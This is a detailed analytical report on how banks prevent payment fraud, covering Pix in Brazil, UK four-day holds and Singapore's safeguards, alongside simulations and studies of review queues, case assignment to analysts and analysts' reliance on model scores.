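The 9% used for *q* is only illustrative. It is an average over cases that victims reported, often long after the payment, and a bank that flagged a transfer within a few minutes might recover more. The 9% also excludes money returned because the receiver's bank blocked a suspicious incoming transfer on its own initiative. Zeimarani and colleagues put the share of money returned this way at about 18% in 2025. That recovery doesn't depend on the paying bank's flag, so the model should account for it by lowering *L* rather than raising *q*.

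The MED's recovery rate rose to 14.2% between February and April 2026, after new rules required receiving banks to block the balance as soon as they got a fraud report. How much of the rise the rules caused is unclear, because banks could adopt the new procedures at their own pace until 10 May and the cases changed too. Compared with the monthly average for 2025, the number of full refunds fell by 32%, while the average full refund grew from R$604 to R$1,574. Zeimarani and colleagues switched on the new rules in their simulator and reproduced only about a third of the rise.

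Since 11 May 2026, the central bank's system has also traced money beyond the first account. It follows the outgoing transfers, selects those most likely to carry the stolen money, and sends each receiving bank a request to block the balance and investigate. In the training slides' worked example, a victim has lost R$1,000 and the first account is empty. The system recovers R$200 from one mule, nothing from another, R$50 from a third and the remaining R$750 from a fourth. Real cases will often go worse, because a refund requires an unbroken chain of transfers that the receiving banks have accepted as fraudulent, and one rejected report can cut off every account behind it. When Zeimarani and colleagues wrote their paper, the central bank's figures ended in April, before this tracing began, and their projection of about 24% rests on an assumed length for the chains of mules.

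### Warnings

A bank's mildest option before the money leaves is to warn the customer, which delays an honest customer by a few seconds. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025) describes alerts that some banks show before the customer authorises a transfer, for example when the receiver is new to the customer, has many fraud markings or is about to get an unusually large sum.

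A warning is useless against a thief who has taken over the account, because the thief reads it instead of the customer. It can work on a customer who is being deceived, but she sees it while someone she trusts is telling her to carry on. Customers also take warnings less seriously when they see them often. At last year's rate of accepted complaints, if a bank warned customers about 1% of Pix transfers and caught 90% of frauds that way, only one warning in 200 would concern a real fraud.

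An opinion article in The Paypers cites Trace Fooshee of the research firm Datos Insights, who compares banks' generic messages to airline safety briefings. The article recommends warnings that fit the customer's situation, such as one for a customer who has just added a payee and is about to send a large sum while on a phone call. This seems sensible, but the article gives no trial results to support it.

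### Why a deceived customer passes identity checks

In an authorised push payment scam, the victim sends the money herself. In some places, most scams are of this kind. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of scam cases in the first half of the year. In most cases, the scammers never gained direct control of an account.

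A step-up check can catch a thief, but a deceived customer passes it because she has the right phone, face and password. Suppose that 95% of genuine customers pass a check, whether or not they have been deceived, and 10% of thieves do. If a payment has a 10% chance of fraud and all of that risk is account theft, a pass lowers the chance to 1.2%. If four-fifths of the risk instead comes from deceived customers, roughly the Singapore proportion, a pass lowers the chance only to 8.4%, which is still above the 7.4% at which blocking becomes better than approving. Out of 100 such payments, the check would stop about two frauds, and four or five honest customers would fail it.

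A bank that treats a passed authentication check as proof that a payment is legitimate can make matters worse by releasing a payment it would otherwise have held. Some thieves pass these checks, and so do some customers who have been tricked. The Singapore police describe victims who approve transactions with their own digital tokens because they think they are paying a small fee to have a parcel redelivered.

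To detect that a customer is being deceived, the bank needs evidence about the situation as well as her identity. The receiving account can provide some of it, and her behaviour in the app may too. Help Net Security's *Banks look for fraud signals in customer behavior* covers a survey by ThreatMark, a fraud-detection vendor, which lists unusual hesitation, repeated steps and an uncharacteristically large transfer to a new payee as possible signs. 83% of institutions rated this kind of analysis as effective against such scams, but only 18% were using it, so most of those ratings came from institutions that weren't using it.

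Sometimes the bank has to ask the customer about a payment. The Paypers describes a service from Refine Intelligence in which the bank phones the customer and analyses the conversation for signs of coercion, such as answers that sound scripted or a demand for secrecy. A call can reveal facts that aren't in the transaction records, but a victim may also repeat the fraudster's story. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that analysts refuse only 55% of the scam payments they review, compared with 85% of payments from stolen accounts. They assume a higher rate for stolen accounts because account theft leaves traces on the device.

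### Limits

Limiting the amount a customer can transfer reduces fraud losses without requiring the bank to detect the fraud. Since November 2024, customers of Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, can send at most R$200 at a time and R$1,000 a day from a phone they have not registered with their bank. The central bank also caps transfers from personal accounts at R$1,000 between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., unless the customer has raised the limit.

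The R$200 cap is well placed, because only 21% of transfers between individuals in 2025 were of R$200 or more, while the average accepted fraud complaint concerned R$1,975. Most honest people with a new phone would hardly notice the cap, although someone who had to use that phone to pay the rent would. Limits also change the other thresholds. If a cap cut *L* from $500 to $200 in the running example, the threshold for blocking rather than approving would rise from 7.4% to 16.7%, so the bank could let more doubtful customers through.

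The cap on unregistered phones does not protect a victim who pays from her own phone. If the payment exceeds another limit, she can split it into smaller payments or, where the rules allow, raise the limit herself.

### Holds, and what happens when time runs out

A hold keeps *q* at 1 while someone investigates. It also delays the payment, and the cost model has so far assigned no cost to that delay. Let *h* be the average cost of the delay to an honest customer. If we again ignore wrongful refusals, holding is better than approving when *p* exceeds (*r* + *h*) / (*sL* + *h*). If the delay costs $10, the threshold in the example rises from 1% to 3.4%. If it costs $40, as much as an outright block, the threshold is 10%.

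The law limits how long a bank may wait, and the limits range from seconds to days.

| Payment | Longest hold | When the time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Instant euro transfer in the EU | Ten seconds to complete the whole transfer | Too short for human review |
| Outgoing Pix transfer | 30 minutes by day, 60 at night | The transfer settles if nobody has refused it |
| Incoming Pix transfer | 72 hours | The receiver gets the money unless the bank has confirmed the fraud |
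| UK transfer in sterling | End of the fourth business day after the order | The bank must send the payment or refuse it |

Since October 2025, a 2024 EU regulation has required banks in the euro area to let customers send instant transfers, which must arrive within ten seconds. No analyst can open a case, let alone call anyone, in that time, so the bank's software has to send the payment or refuse it.

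On Pix, a reviewer has time to act on a held payment, but only if she gets to the case before the hold expires. If she doesn't, the payment goes through, so the victim still loses her money and honest customers are delayed for no benefit.

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a payment for up to three business days beyond the usual deadline if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer is committing fraud. Before then, a bank could warn a customer about a suspected scam but generally had to carry out a valid order (Evans and Patel, 2024, *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*). It had to process or decline a transfer by the end of the next business day (BBC, *Banks to put four-day hold on suspicious payments*). The government wanted to give banks time to "break the spell" that fraudsters cast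 over their victims (UK government, *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*).

By the end of the business day after the order, the bank must establish its grounds and tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains that the grounds need "an objective factual foundation" and that an unusual payment calls only for further enquiry. At the cost model's 1% threshold, a bank would delay 99 honest payments for each fraud, and a score that low probably would not count as reasonable grounds. A UK bank can still use a low score to decide which payments to look into on the first day, but it needs more than that for the longer delay.

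A bank may use the extra time only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide, such as the police or the receiver's bank. It must send the payment as soon as it has established that it should. If it is still suspicious on the fourth day but has learned nothing new, it has no more right to refuse than it had before the delay. Refusal may not protect the victim. Firms told the Financial Conduct Authority that a customer who trusts the fraudster might pay through another provider.

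The bank must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes directly, including a third party's fee for late payment. It doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment, so a delay can harm the customer more than it costs the bank. House purchases are an obvious worry, and The Global Treasurer's *New Four-Day Freeze on Suspicious Payments Sparks Mortgage Concerns* (2024) describes unease in the property market. Ben Donaldson of UK Finance, which represents the banks, expected them to use the power to delay payments "fairly sparingly".

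Singapore's banks use a hold as a cooling-off period. Since 15 October 2025, they have held some digital payments for 24 hours, or rejected them, when an account appears to be emptying quickly because of a scam, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). The rule applies when more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within a day. The customer reviews the payment during the 24 hours, which works well if a thief made it, but a customer who made it herself under a scammer's influence has to change her mind in time.

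The rule covers few scams but potentially much of the money lost. It applies only when more than S$25,000 leaves the account, and 78% of the scam cases that Singapore's police recorded in the first half of 2026 involved less than S$10,000. Judging by the police's breakdown of cases by size, those smaller cases made up at most about 11% of the S$410.6 million lost.

### How often the holds are right

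There is very little public evidence on how often banks delay payments or how much fraud their checks prevent. Zeimarani and colleagues know of no public figure for how much fraud Brazilian banks prevent by scoring outgoing payments. The Financial Conduct Authority expects UK banks to record the grounds for each delay, its length, and whether the payment went ahead. It planned to collect data through its ordinary supervision before consulting on permanent reporting, but there appears to be no public count of delayed payments.

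In a written reply to parliament, Singapore's government acknowledged that "a substantial number" of flagged transactions turn out to be legitimate, but it gave no figures (Mondo Visione, *Written reply to Singapore parliamentary questions on the shared responsibility*). One newspaper reader complained about delays to genuine transfers, and another wanted banks to exempt transfers to a customer's own accounts elsewhere, according to an official response carried by Mondo Visione (2025).

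Even complete records would be hard to interpret. A payment that goes ahead after a hold may have been honest, or it may have been a fraud whose victim insisted on paying. When the bank refuses a payment, it cannot observe whether the payment would have been fraudulent, which is the selective-labels problem again. To measure accuracy, a bank would have to check whether completed payments were later reported as fraud and investigate a sample of the refused ones.

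### Restricting an account

Banks can also act on the account that receives the money. A Brazilian bank that suspects an incoming Pix transfer is fraudulent can block the funds for up to 72 hours while it investigates. Since September 2025, it can do this for business accounts as well as personal ones. The receiving bank can catch a scam that the paying bank missed because it sees what else has been coming into the account, but it may miss a mule account with no suspicious history. A mistaken block can also keep an honest business from using its takings for up to three days.

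Sharing information helps banks find more scam accounts. In a Singapore trial, the police gave selected banks lists of accounts linked to scams. For each account on the lists, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported.

Singapore's police count S$97.7 million of scam losses as "recovered" in the first half of 2026, but a footnote explains that this is money they froze in the accounts of scammers and mules, not money that victims got back. This is 24% of losses, but it isn't comparable with Brazil's 9% because the two figures measure different things. According to *Data on persons who have unknowingly received funds*, from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, the government doesn't track how many account holders received scam money unknowingly or how long they waited for access to their accounts.

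The most drastic option is to restrict the suspected victim's banking. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025* notes that Singapore's police have been able to order banks to do this since 1 July 2025. An order suspends the person's transfers, cash-machine access and credit, though they can still withdraw money for living expenses. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* describes it as a last resort that lasts 30 days and can be renewed up to five times, for a total of about six months. It is meant for people whom neither a warning nor a phone call can persuade. It doesn't stop them from handing over cash or gold in person, which the police report as a continuing trend in some scams.

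Singapore's police have rarely used the power, issuing 12 orders by 15 February 2026 (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, 2026). In the following half-year count, people in Singapore reported more than 13,000 scams in which they had made the transfers themselves. Of the 12 orders, nine were still in force, two had run to the legal maximum, and the police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed to be at risk. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved those requests. A member of parliament asked about milder versions, such as a transfer limit that exempted regular bill payments. The minister replied that banks would need to change their systems significantly and that the government had decided not to make this a priority.

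## Review queues: analyst capacity, deadlines and case assignment

An analyst may not reach a held payment before the hold expires if too many other cases are waiting. A threshold calculated from the costs of errors does not account for the length of the queue, so if suspicious payments double overnight, the same threshold sends twice as many cases to the same team.

### How a queue fails

Suppose three analysts receive enough held transfers to keep five busy. At best they can decide three-fifths of them, so at least 40% will expire. The outcome can be much worse if they take cases in order of arrival, because the oldest case in an overloaded queue is also the closest to its deadline. Analysts can then work all day and stop almost no fraudulent transfers. For example, an analyst who opens a case 27 minutes into a 30-minute hold and needs six minutes to decide it finishes three minutes after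 the money has gone.

Zeimarani and colleagues used PixSim, their Pix simulator, to test how fraud losses change when a review team is too small. It simulates 1.08 million accounts that make about 36 million transfers in 30 days. Many of the settings come directly from the central bank's rules and data. The researchers fitted four others, such as the chance that criminals abandon a mule account after a fraud report, each to match one published figure for 2025. They then ran the model at full scale without further changes. In the simulation, 9.6% of the value of accepted fraud complaints was returned, compared with 9.0% in reality. The researchers had no source for some settings, including the analysts' speed and accuracy, so they made assumptions and listed them publicly.

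They compared four main policies:

- **No intervention:** every transfer settles.
- **Capped holds:** the system holds transfers that score above a cutoff, up to an hourly maximum.
- **Holds plus blocks:** the system also has a higher cutoff, above which it blocks transfers without review.
- **Queue-aware holds:** the cutoff for a hold rises as the queue grows, and only analysts can refuse a transfer.

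The researchers set the cutoffs on separate simulated data and did not change them afterwards. They then tested every policy on the same 20 simulated periods of 20 days. Each period had roughly 1,900 payments by fraud victims, which totalled R$3.25 million on average. The main measure was the share of the victims' money that was neither stopped nor recovered.

### Six analysts and three

| Policy | Lost, six analysts | Lost, three analysts | Caught at the victim's payment, six analysts | Caught at the victim's payment, three analysts |
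|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.5% | 78.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Capped holds | 40.8% | 52.7% | 32.4% | 22.2% |
| Holds plus blocks | 12.1% | 32.0% | 56.5% | 24.4% |
| Queue-aware holds | 22.1% | 31.4% | 51.6% | 40.2% |

With six analysts, the policy with automatic blocks did best by a wide margin, because it blocked the highest-scoring transfers without using analysts' time. It also refused more honest transfers than the queue-aware policy, 404 per period against 302. Analysts accounted for 361 of those 404 wrongful refusals and the automatic rule for 43. This split depends heavily on the assumption that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the honest transfers they see.

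With three analysts, 77% of that policy's holds expired unreviewed. The queue-aware policy held fewer transfers, and only 12% of its holds expired. The two policies now lost almost the same amount. The blocking policy lost 0.6 percentage points more, with a 95% interval from 1.9 points less to 3.0 points more. Halving the team had raised the blocking policy's losses by 10.6 points relative to the queue-aware policy's, and the change went in the same direction in all 20 periods.

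The last two columns of the table are more relevant to a single bank. In the simulation, every bank in Brazil applies the same policy, so the system can miss a victim's payment and still stop the mule from sending the money on. The money then stays in the first account, where the return mechanism can reach it. With three analysts, the blocking policy saved 27.4% of the victims' money this way, more than it caught at the victims' own payments, but a bank acting alone could not count on those savings. With the smaller team, the queue-aware policy caught 40% at the victim's payment, compared with 24% for the blocking policy.

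### Team size and shift times

The researchers also tested teams of four and five analysts on ten of the 20 periods. The second column of this table gives the smallest share of holds that must expire if the work occupies five analysts, as designed.

| Analysts | Unavoidable expiry | Expired, holds plus blocks | Expired, queue-aware | Lost, holds plus blocks | Lost, queue-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
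| 6 | 0% | 2% | 1% | 13.1% | 22.0% |
| 5 | 0% | 19% | 1% | 18.1% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 20% | 59% | 3% | 29.0% | 24.4% |
| 3 | 40% | 77% | 12% | 34.1% | 31.9% |

Under the blocking policy, far more holds expired than the shortage of analysts made unavoidable. Zeimarani and colleagues don't break down the excess, but much of it probably came from analysts starting old cases too late to finish them, since the simulated analysts took cases strictly in order of arrival. Skipping cases with too little time left might help a real team, though the simulation did not test this.

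With four analysts, the queue-aware policy appeared to overtake the blocking one by 4.6 points. Because the researchers had found this while comparing several team sizes, they first set a criterion for confirming it and then ran ten new periods. The gap shrank to 1.7 points, and its interval included zero. The results therefore support the claim that fixed cutoffs lose their advantage as the team shrinks, but not the claim that the queue-aware policy then reduces losses more.

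The timing of shifts mattered as much as the number of analysts. When the researchers spread six analysts' hours evenly over the day and night, 52% of the blocking policy's holds expired and the share of money lost was 27.1%. When they matched the same hours to when payments arrive, only 2% of holds expired and the share lost fell to 12.1%. A bank could make this change without hiring anyone or improving its model.

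A large enough surge in fraud will overwhelm a team on any schedule. With five times as much fraud, the same six analysts and the same cutoffs, every policy caught only 9% to 16% of the victims' money before it left. The queue-aware policy failed because too many transfers scored above 99.9%, the highest its cutoff could go, and more than half of its holds expired.

### When the scores are weak

The researchers then made the model worse by adding random noise to its scores. They measured its quality by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fraud above a random honest transfer. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. They also added R$50 plus 2% of the amount to a policy's cost for every honest transfer it refused. The costs below are shares of the victims' money at stake.

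| AUC | Cost, holds plus blocks | Honest transfers it refused | Cost, queue-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 13% | 407 | 22% |
| 0.90 | 21% | 489 | 34% |
| 0.87 | 33% | 796 | 75% |
| 0.82 | 61% | 1,954 | 76% |
| 0.70 | 781% | 422,800 | 75% |

Doing nothing cost 78%. With the weakest model, so many transfers tied for the top score that the blocking cutoff could not separate them, and the system blocked them all. The harm to honest customers came to about R$24 million, several times what the fraudsters would have taken.

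The queue-aware policy broke down earlier, at an AUC of 0.87, again because its cutoff had reached the maximum. Its 75% in the last row is slightly better than doing nothing, although Zeimarani and colleagues call no intervention the best choice there. The difference means little because 99.8% of the policy's holds expired. The cost measure also omits the delay to honest customers whose transfers were held for no benefit, so it makes any policy with many expired holds look better than it is.

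A variant that held a set share of the highest scores, and reduced that share as the queue grew, still worked at 0.87 and lost 41%. With a good model it did slightly worse than the original version, and with three analysts it did much worse, losing 39.9% instead of 31.4%.

AUC can be a poor guide to how a model will perform in a queue, because it averages over millions of honest transfers that no analyst would ever see. When the researchers removed the central directory's payment counts from the model's inputs, the AUC rose to 0.99, but the precision of the holds fell from 6.3% to 2.8%, and the share of victims' money that the system held or blocked fell from 88% to 43%. A bank learns more by checking precision among the cases that would reach its analysts.

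### How far to trust the simulation

The 12.1% loss is not a forecast for any bank, because the model relies on assumed analysts and universal adoption of one policy. Its simulated fraud may also be unrealistically easy to detect, and there is no public data on how good real banks' scores are. At an AUC of 0.82, blocks and holds together cut the money lost by only 27%, from 78.2% to 57.4%.

Another weakness is that the simulated mules do little except receive money and pass it on. When the simulation used ordinary customers as mules instead, the return mechanism recovered 79% of the money, nearly nine times the real rate, because those accounts had balances to seize. Neither version of the simulation fits all the evidence. The finding that fixed cutoffs overwhelm a small team is easier to believe than any particular percentage, because it follows from simple arithmetic on the number of cases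 and the hours analysts have.

### Putting a price on the queue

PixSim's queue-aware policy raises its cutoff by a rule that its designers chose and did not optimise. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out what the best rule would be in a simpler setting, where a machine either answers a question or passes it to an expert who is always right. The system should pass a question on only if

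(1 − *h*) × *c* > *M*

where *h* is the probability that the machine is right, *c* is the cost of a wrong answer, and *M* is the marginal cost of a review. *M* includes the expert's time and the extra waiting that one more case causes, both now and later. It grows with the queue, so the system should keep more doubtful answers for itself when the experts are busy.

The same idea applies to the running example, where a review costs $4. Suppose each waiting case also costs the bank $1 for every review that must finish before its result is ready, including its own. A new case with nine ahead of it adds $10 in waiting costs, so its review costs $14 in total.

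| Cases already waiting | Full cost of one more review | Chance of fraud at which review is cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 | 1.7% to 23.9% |
| 9 | $14 | 4.0% to 17.4% |
| 19 | $24 | 6.5% to 10.1% |
| 23 | $28 | None |

As the review queue grows, a bank should send analysts payments from a narrower range of fraud scores, approving more at the low end and blocking more at the high end. If the queue gets long enough, the bank should stop adding payments to it. PixSim tested automatic blocks and queue-aware cutoffs separately, so it can't show how well a policy that combines them would work.

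These figures are too low for a real queue because they leave out deadlines and the delay to cases that arrive later. On Pix, one more hold can delay another past its time limit, and the result is then a missed fraud instead of a few more minutes of waiting.

Saketos and colleagues tested their rule on school mathematics and medical questions answered by language models. Taking account of the queue made no difference when the experts cleared each question before the next arrived, but ignoring it gave much worse results when they worked more slowly. Their system also has to estimate how accurate the machine is, and it gets evidence only from the questions it passes to the experts. It therefore starts with pessimistic estimates and sends more questions to the experts at first. If it started with optimistic estimates, an error in them could go uncorrected, because nobody checks the answers that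 the system accepts. Deng's approach similarly keeps cases with analysts until there is enough evidence to automate them. With either approach, a new system needs spare review capacity at the start.

### Which cases a person should get

A bank with limited review time also has to choose which doubtful cases to send to analysts. The simplest method, rejection learning, sends the cases the model is least sure about. Learning to defer also takes into account whether the analyst would do better than the model.

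Suppose an analyst has time to review one more case. On a possible scam, the model has a 55% chance of being right and she has a 60% chance. On a possible account theft, the model has an 80% chance, but she would have a 98% chance after phoning the customer. Rejection learning would assign her the scam, raising the chance of a correct decision by 5 percentage points, while learning to defer would assign her the theft, raising it by 18.

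*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses fraud at online merchants to explain why early versions of learning to defer were hard to use. Most needed a human decision on every case in the training data, and the versions for teams needed one from every member. If all ten members of a team review every case, the team gets through a tenth as many cases as it would by dividing them up. Some versions also trained the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model could specialise in the cases it would keep. If the analysts are away, such a model is of little use on the cases it would have passed to them.

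These methods also chose the best person for each case separately, which can overload the best analyst. Suppose a senior analyst is right on 95% of thefts and 80% of scams, and a junior one on 90% of thefts and 55% of scams. There is one theft and one scam to review, and each analyst has time for one case. The expected number of correct decisions is 1.50 if the senior analyst takes the theft and the junior one takes the scam, and 1.70 if they swap.

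### Assigning cases within each analyst's capacity

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed a system called DeCCaF to solve this problem for a whole team. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates the probability that each analyst would decide the case correctly. It uses the features of the case and the analyst's identity, and it needs only one analyst's decision on each past case.
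3. A solver takes a batch of cases and chooses an automatic acceptance, an automatic rejection or a particular analyst for each. It looks for the set of choices with the highest total probability of being correct, while giving each analyst the number of cases she has time for.

The published formula for the third step has a misprint. It minimises that total, which would select the assignments most likely to be wrong, but the text describes maximising it.

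Training weights each past case in proportion to the cost of getting it wrong, so both models are fitted mainly to avoid the most expensive errors. In the central scenarios, a wrongful rejection costs 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, so one missed fraud costs about as much as 17 or 18 wrongful rejections.

The researchers, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested DeCCaF on one million synthetic applications for bank accounts, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model first chose which applications to review. At the stricter of its two settings, it missed 48% of the frauds in the later months of data, so the bank would have accepted those applications whatever assignment method it used.

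Nine synthetic analysts and the classifier then each handled about a tenth of the selected cases. The researchers created each analyst's decisions by reversing some of the correct answers, with a probability that depended on the application and the first model's score. They ran six scenarios, combining two settings of the first model with three cost ratios. The table gives the average cost per 100 cases, where one missed fraud counts as 1.

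| Legitimate applications sent for review | Cost ratio | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

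One-vs-all, an earlier method, trains a separate model for each analyst and sends each case to the analyst most likely to be right, or to the next best if that analyst has no capacity left. DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every scenario, although in the first row of the table its lead over random assignment and one-vs-all was too small to be meaningful. The paper reports an average cost reduction of 8.4% without naming the baseline. The baseline is probably one-vs-all, since the table implies a reduction of about 9% against one-vs-all and 13% against random assignment.

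The gains depend on whether the analysts' mistakes are predictable. At the lowest cost ratio, the model of their mistakes ranked cases worse than chance, so any benefit had to come from choosing which cases to leave to the classifier. The analysts' error rates also differ greatly from those in PixSim. In the second row, the analysts wrongly reject 28% of legitimate applications and miss 17% of frauds, while PixSim's analysts wrongly refuse 3% of honest transfers and miss about 39% of frauds.

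A real bank would find it harder to train the second model because it usually can't find out which of the applicants an analyst rejected were honest, a problem called selective labels. The synthetic data include this information for every case.

### When random assignment does better

An earlier test had a less encouraging result. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) published a dataset of decisions by 50 synthetic analysts on the same kind of bank applications. They compared three ways of assigning cases in 300 scenarios with different workloads and numbers of absent analysts. The simplest, a form of rejection learning, automatically declined the top-scoring 5%, sent the next cases to random analysts until they reached capacity, and accepted the rest. The other two predicted each analyst's errors and assigned cases accordingly.

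Random assignment performed best with the full mix of analysts. Its cost was between 746 and 768, compared with 765 to 790 for the two matching methods and 918 for the model alone. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to identify which analysts were good at catching them. There were probably also few past decisions for each analyst. DeCCaF had about 2,900 for each of its nine analysts, and the same total divided among 50 people would be only about 500 each.

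Matching did better when the analysts were easier to predict. For a team that relied on only a few features of each application, the solver-based version had a cost of 737 to 755, compared with 752 to 766 for random assignment. For a team biased against older applicants, its cost was 682 to 714, compared with 712 to 736 for random assignment. A bank with a large team and few confirmed frauds may therefore gain nothing from matching, and should compare it with random assignment before paying for it.

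On its own, the model wrongly declined people in one age group about three times as often as those in the other, and with the full mix of analysts, none of the assignment methods changed this disparity much.

### Tired analysts

All of these simulations assume that an analyst is as accurate on her last case as on her first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 was typical. The paper's system, FALCON, factors in how many cases a person has already handled before sending another. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up, and then falls towards 70%.

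FALCON was more accurate than methods that assume people's performance stays constant, when people handled the same share of the work. But the tests used images rather than fraud cases, and simulated people whose tiredness followed curves the researchers chose and who did not regain accuracy after a break during the session. The results show what a bank could gain if its analysts tire in this way, but the bank would have to measure whether they do.

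Fatigue would also change the thresholds. If the reviewer in the running example stopped only 60% of frauds late in her shift, the threshold for blocking would fall from 24.6% to 14.3%. The bank should then block an evening payment with a 20% chance of fraud, even though it would have sent her the same payment for review in the morning.

No published study appears to have tested the matching methods in DeCCaF, FALCON or FiFAR with working fraud analysts. If the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, her error rate will rise and she may look worse than her colleagues. The DeCCaF paper suggests occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh data for retraining the system.

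## How analysts use a model's alerts

In a simulation, researchers set how often an analyst errs. A working analyst knows that the model has flagged the case and usually sees its score, so she may make the same mistakes as the model. If she refuses every payment the system holds, or releases every one, the bank in the running example spends $4 per payment on a decision it could have automated. Review is worth its cost only if she corrects the model's errors more often than she repeats them or adds her own.

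### Automation bias, alert fatigue and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two forms. An analyst makes an error of commission if she refuses an honest payment because its fraud score is high, and an error of omission if she misses a fraud because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people who have seen a tool err stop trusting it and override it even when it is right. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention caused by repeated false alerts.

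A queue with low precision encourages all of these. When 19 of every 20 alerts are false, as with the Pix detector, an analyst who has closed a hundred of them has good reason to expect the next one to be false and may look at it less closely. If she concludes that the model is usually wrong, she may also dismiss the few high scores that she should act on. The volume of alerts also leaves her little time per case, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on decision aids. A hurried analyst may decide a case on an extreme score alone, and she has no time to look for frauds outside the queue.

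A manager who tracks only accuracy can overlook how many frauds analysts miss. If 50 of 1,050 alerts were frauds, someone who closed every alert unread would be right 95.2% of the time but stop none of the frauds. Analysts with the error rates assumed in PixSim would be right 95.3% of the time and stop about 31.

Security teams face the same problem on a larger scale. *CORTEX* (2025) describes teams that receive tens of thousands of alerts a day and cites research that found false-positive rates close to 99%. It gives the breach at the US retailer Target as an example of staff overlooking real warnings.

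### Two experiments with the same three analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested how a model's output affects professional fraud analysts. Three analysts judged real past purchases from an online retailer, all with scores in the range that the retailer sends for human review. They saw only the transaction data for the first 200 purchases, the data and the model's score for the next 200, and the data, the score and an explanation of the score for the rest. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The explanations came from three common methods, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, each used for 300 purchases.

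The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone and 51% of the time when they also saw the model's score. This drop was significant only at the 10% level (*p* = 0.08). With the score, they spent less time on each purchase (45 seconds instead of 60) but caught fewer frauds (25% instead of 36%). When explanations were added, accuracy rose to between 57% and 60%, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

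The sample was also unrealistic because the researchers chose it so that half of the purchases were fraudulent, while the true share in that range of scores was 15%. Analysts who approve most purchases, as they learn to do in their ordinary work, will do badly on such a sample regardless of the information on the screen.

Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022). They used the same three analysts and the same retailer, but kept the true fraud rate and tested each condition on 500 purchases. Analysts could now send a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers also added two kinds of sham explanation. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts such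 as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

They measured performance by the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions instead of by accuracy. They assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the purchase amount and a wrongful refusal costs 0.8 times the amount, so a system with a single threshold would block a purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds 0.8/3.8, or 21%.

| What the analysts saw | Frauds caught | Honest purchases refused | Sent to a senior | Average time | Revenue lost |
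|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 49% | 19% | 5.9% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 49% | 12% | 2.2% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 38% | 11% | 3.2% | 67 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 41% | 12% | 2.8% | 66 s | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 39% | 8% | 2.6% | 58 s | 11.6% |
| With random features | 39% | 10% | 1.2% | 56 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | 30% | 10% | 1.6% | 62 s | 9.7% |

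This time, analysts with the score refused fewer honest customers and decided 28 seconds faster, while catching the same share of frauds. About 22 of those seconds seem to come from sending fewer cases to senior colleagues, since the researchers counted each referral as ten extra minutes. The change in lost revenue was not statistically significant.

None of the explanations improved decisions, and they added between 6 and 16 seconds to each decision. The sham explanations led to much the same results as the real ones, even though analysts rated the sham versions as poor information. With the real explanations, analysts said they were sure of a decision 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 24% with the score alone, but they were right no more often, so asking analysts whether a tool helps them is a poor way to measure whether it does.

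The second experiment is the better guide, but it is small. With about 75 frauds in each condition, a ten-point difference in frauds caught could be chance, so the explanations may have done moderate harm or a little good. Every analyst went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may account for part of the gain in speed. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than live work because there were fewer purchases to review in the time available.

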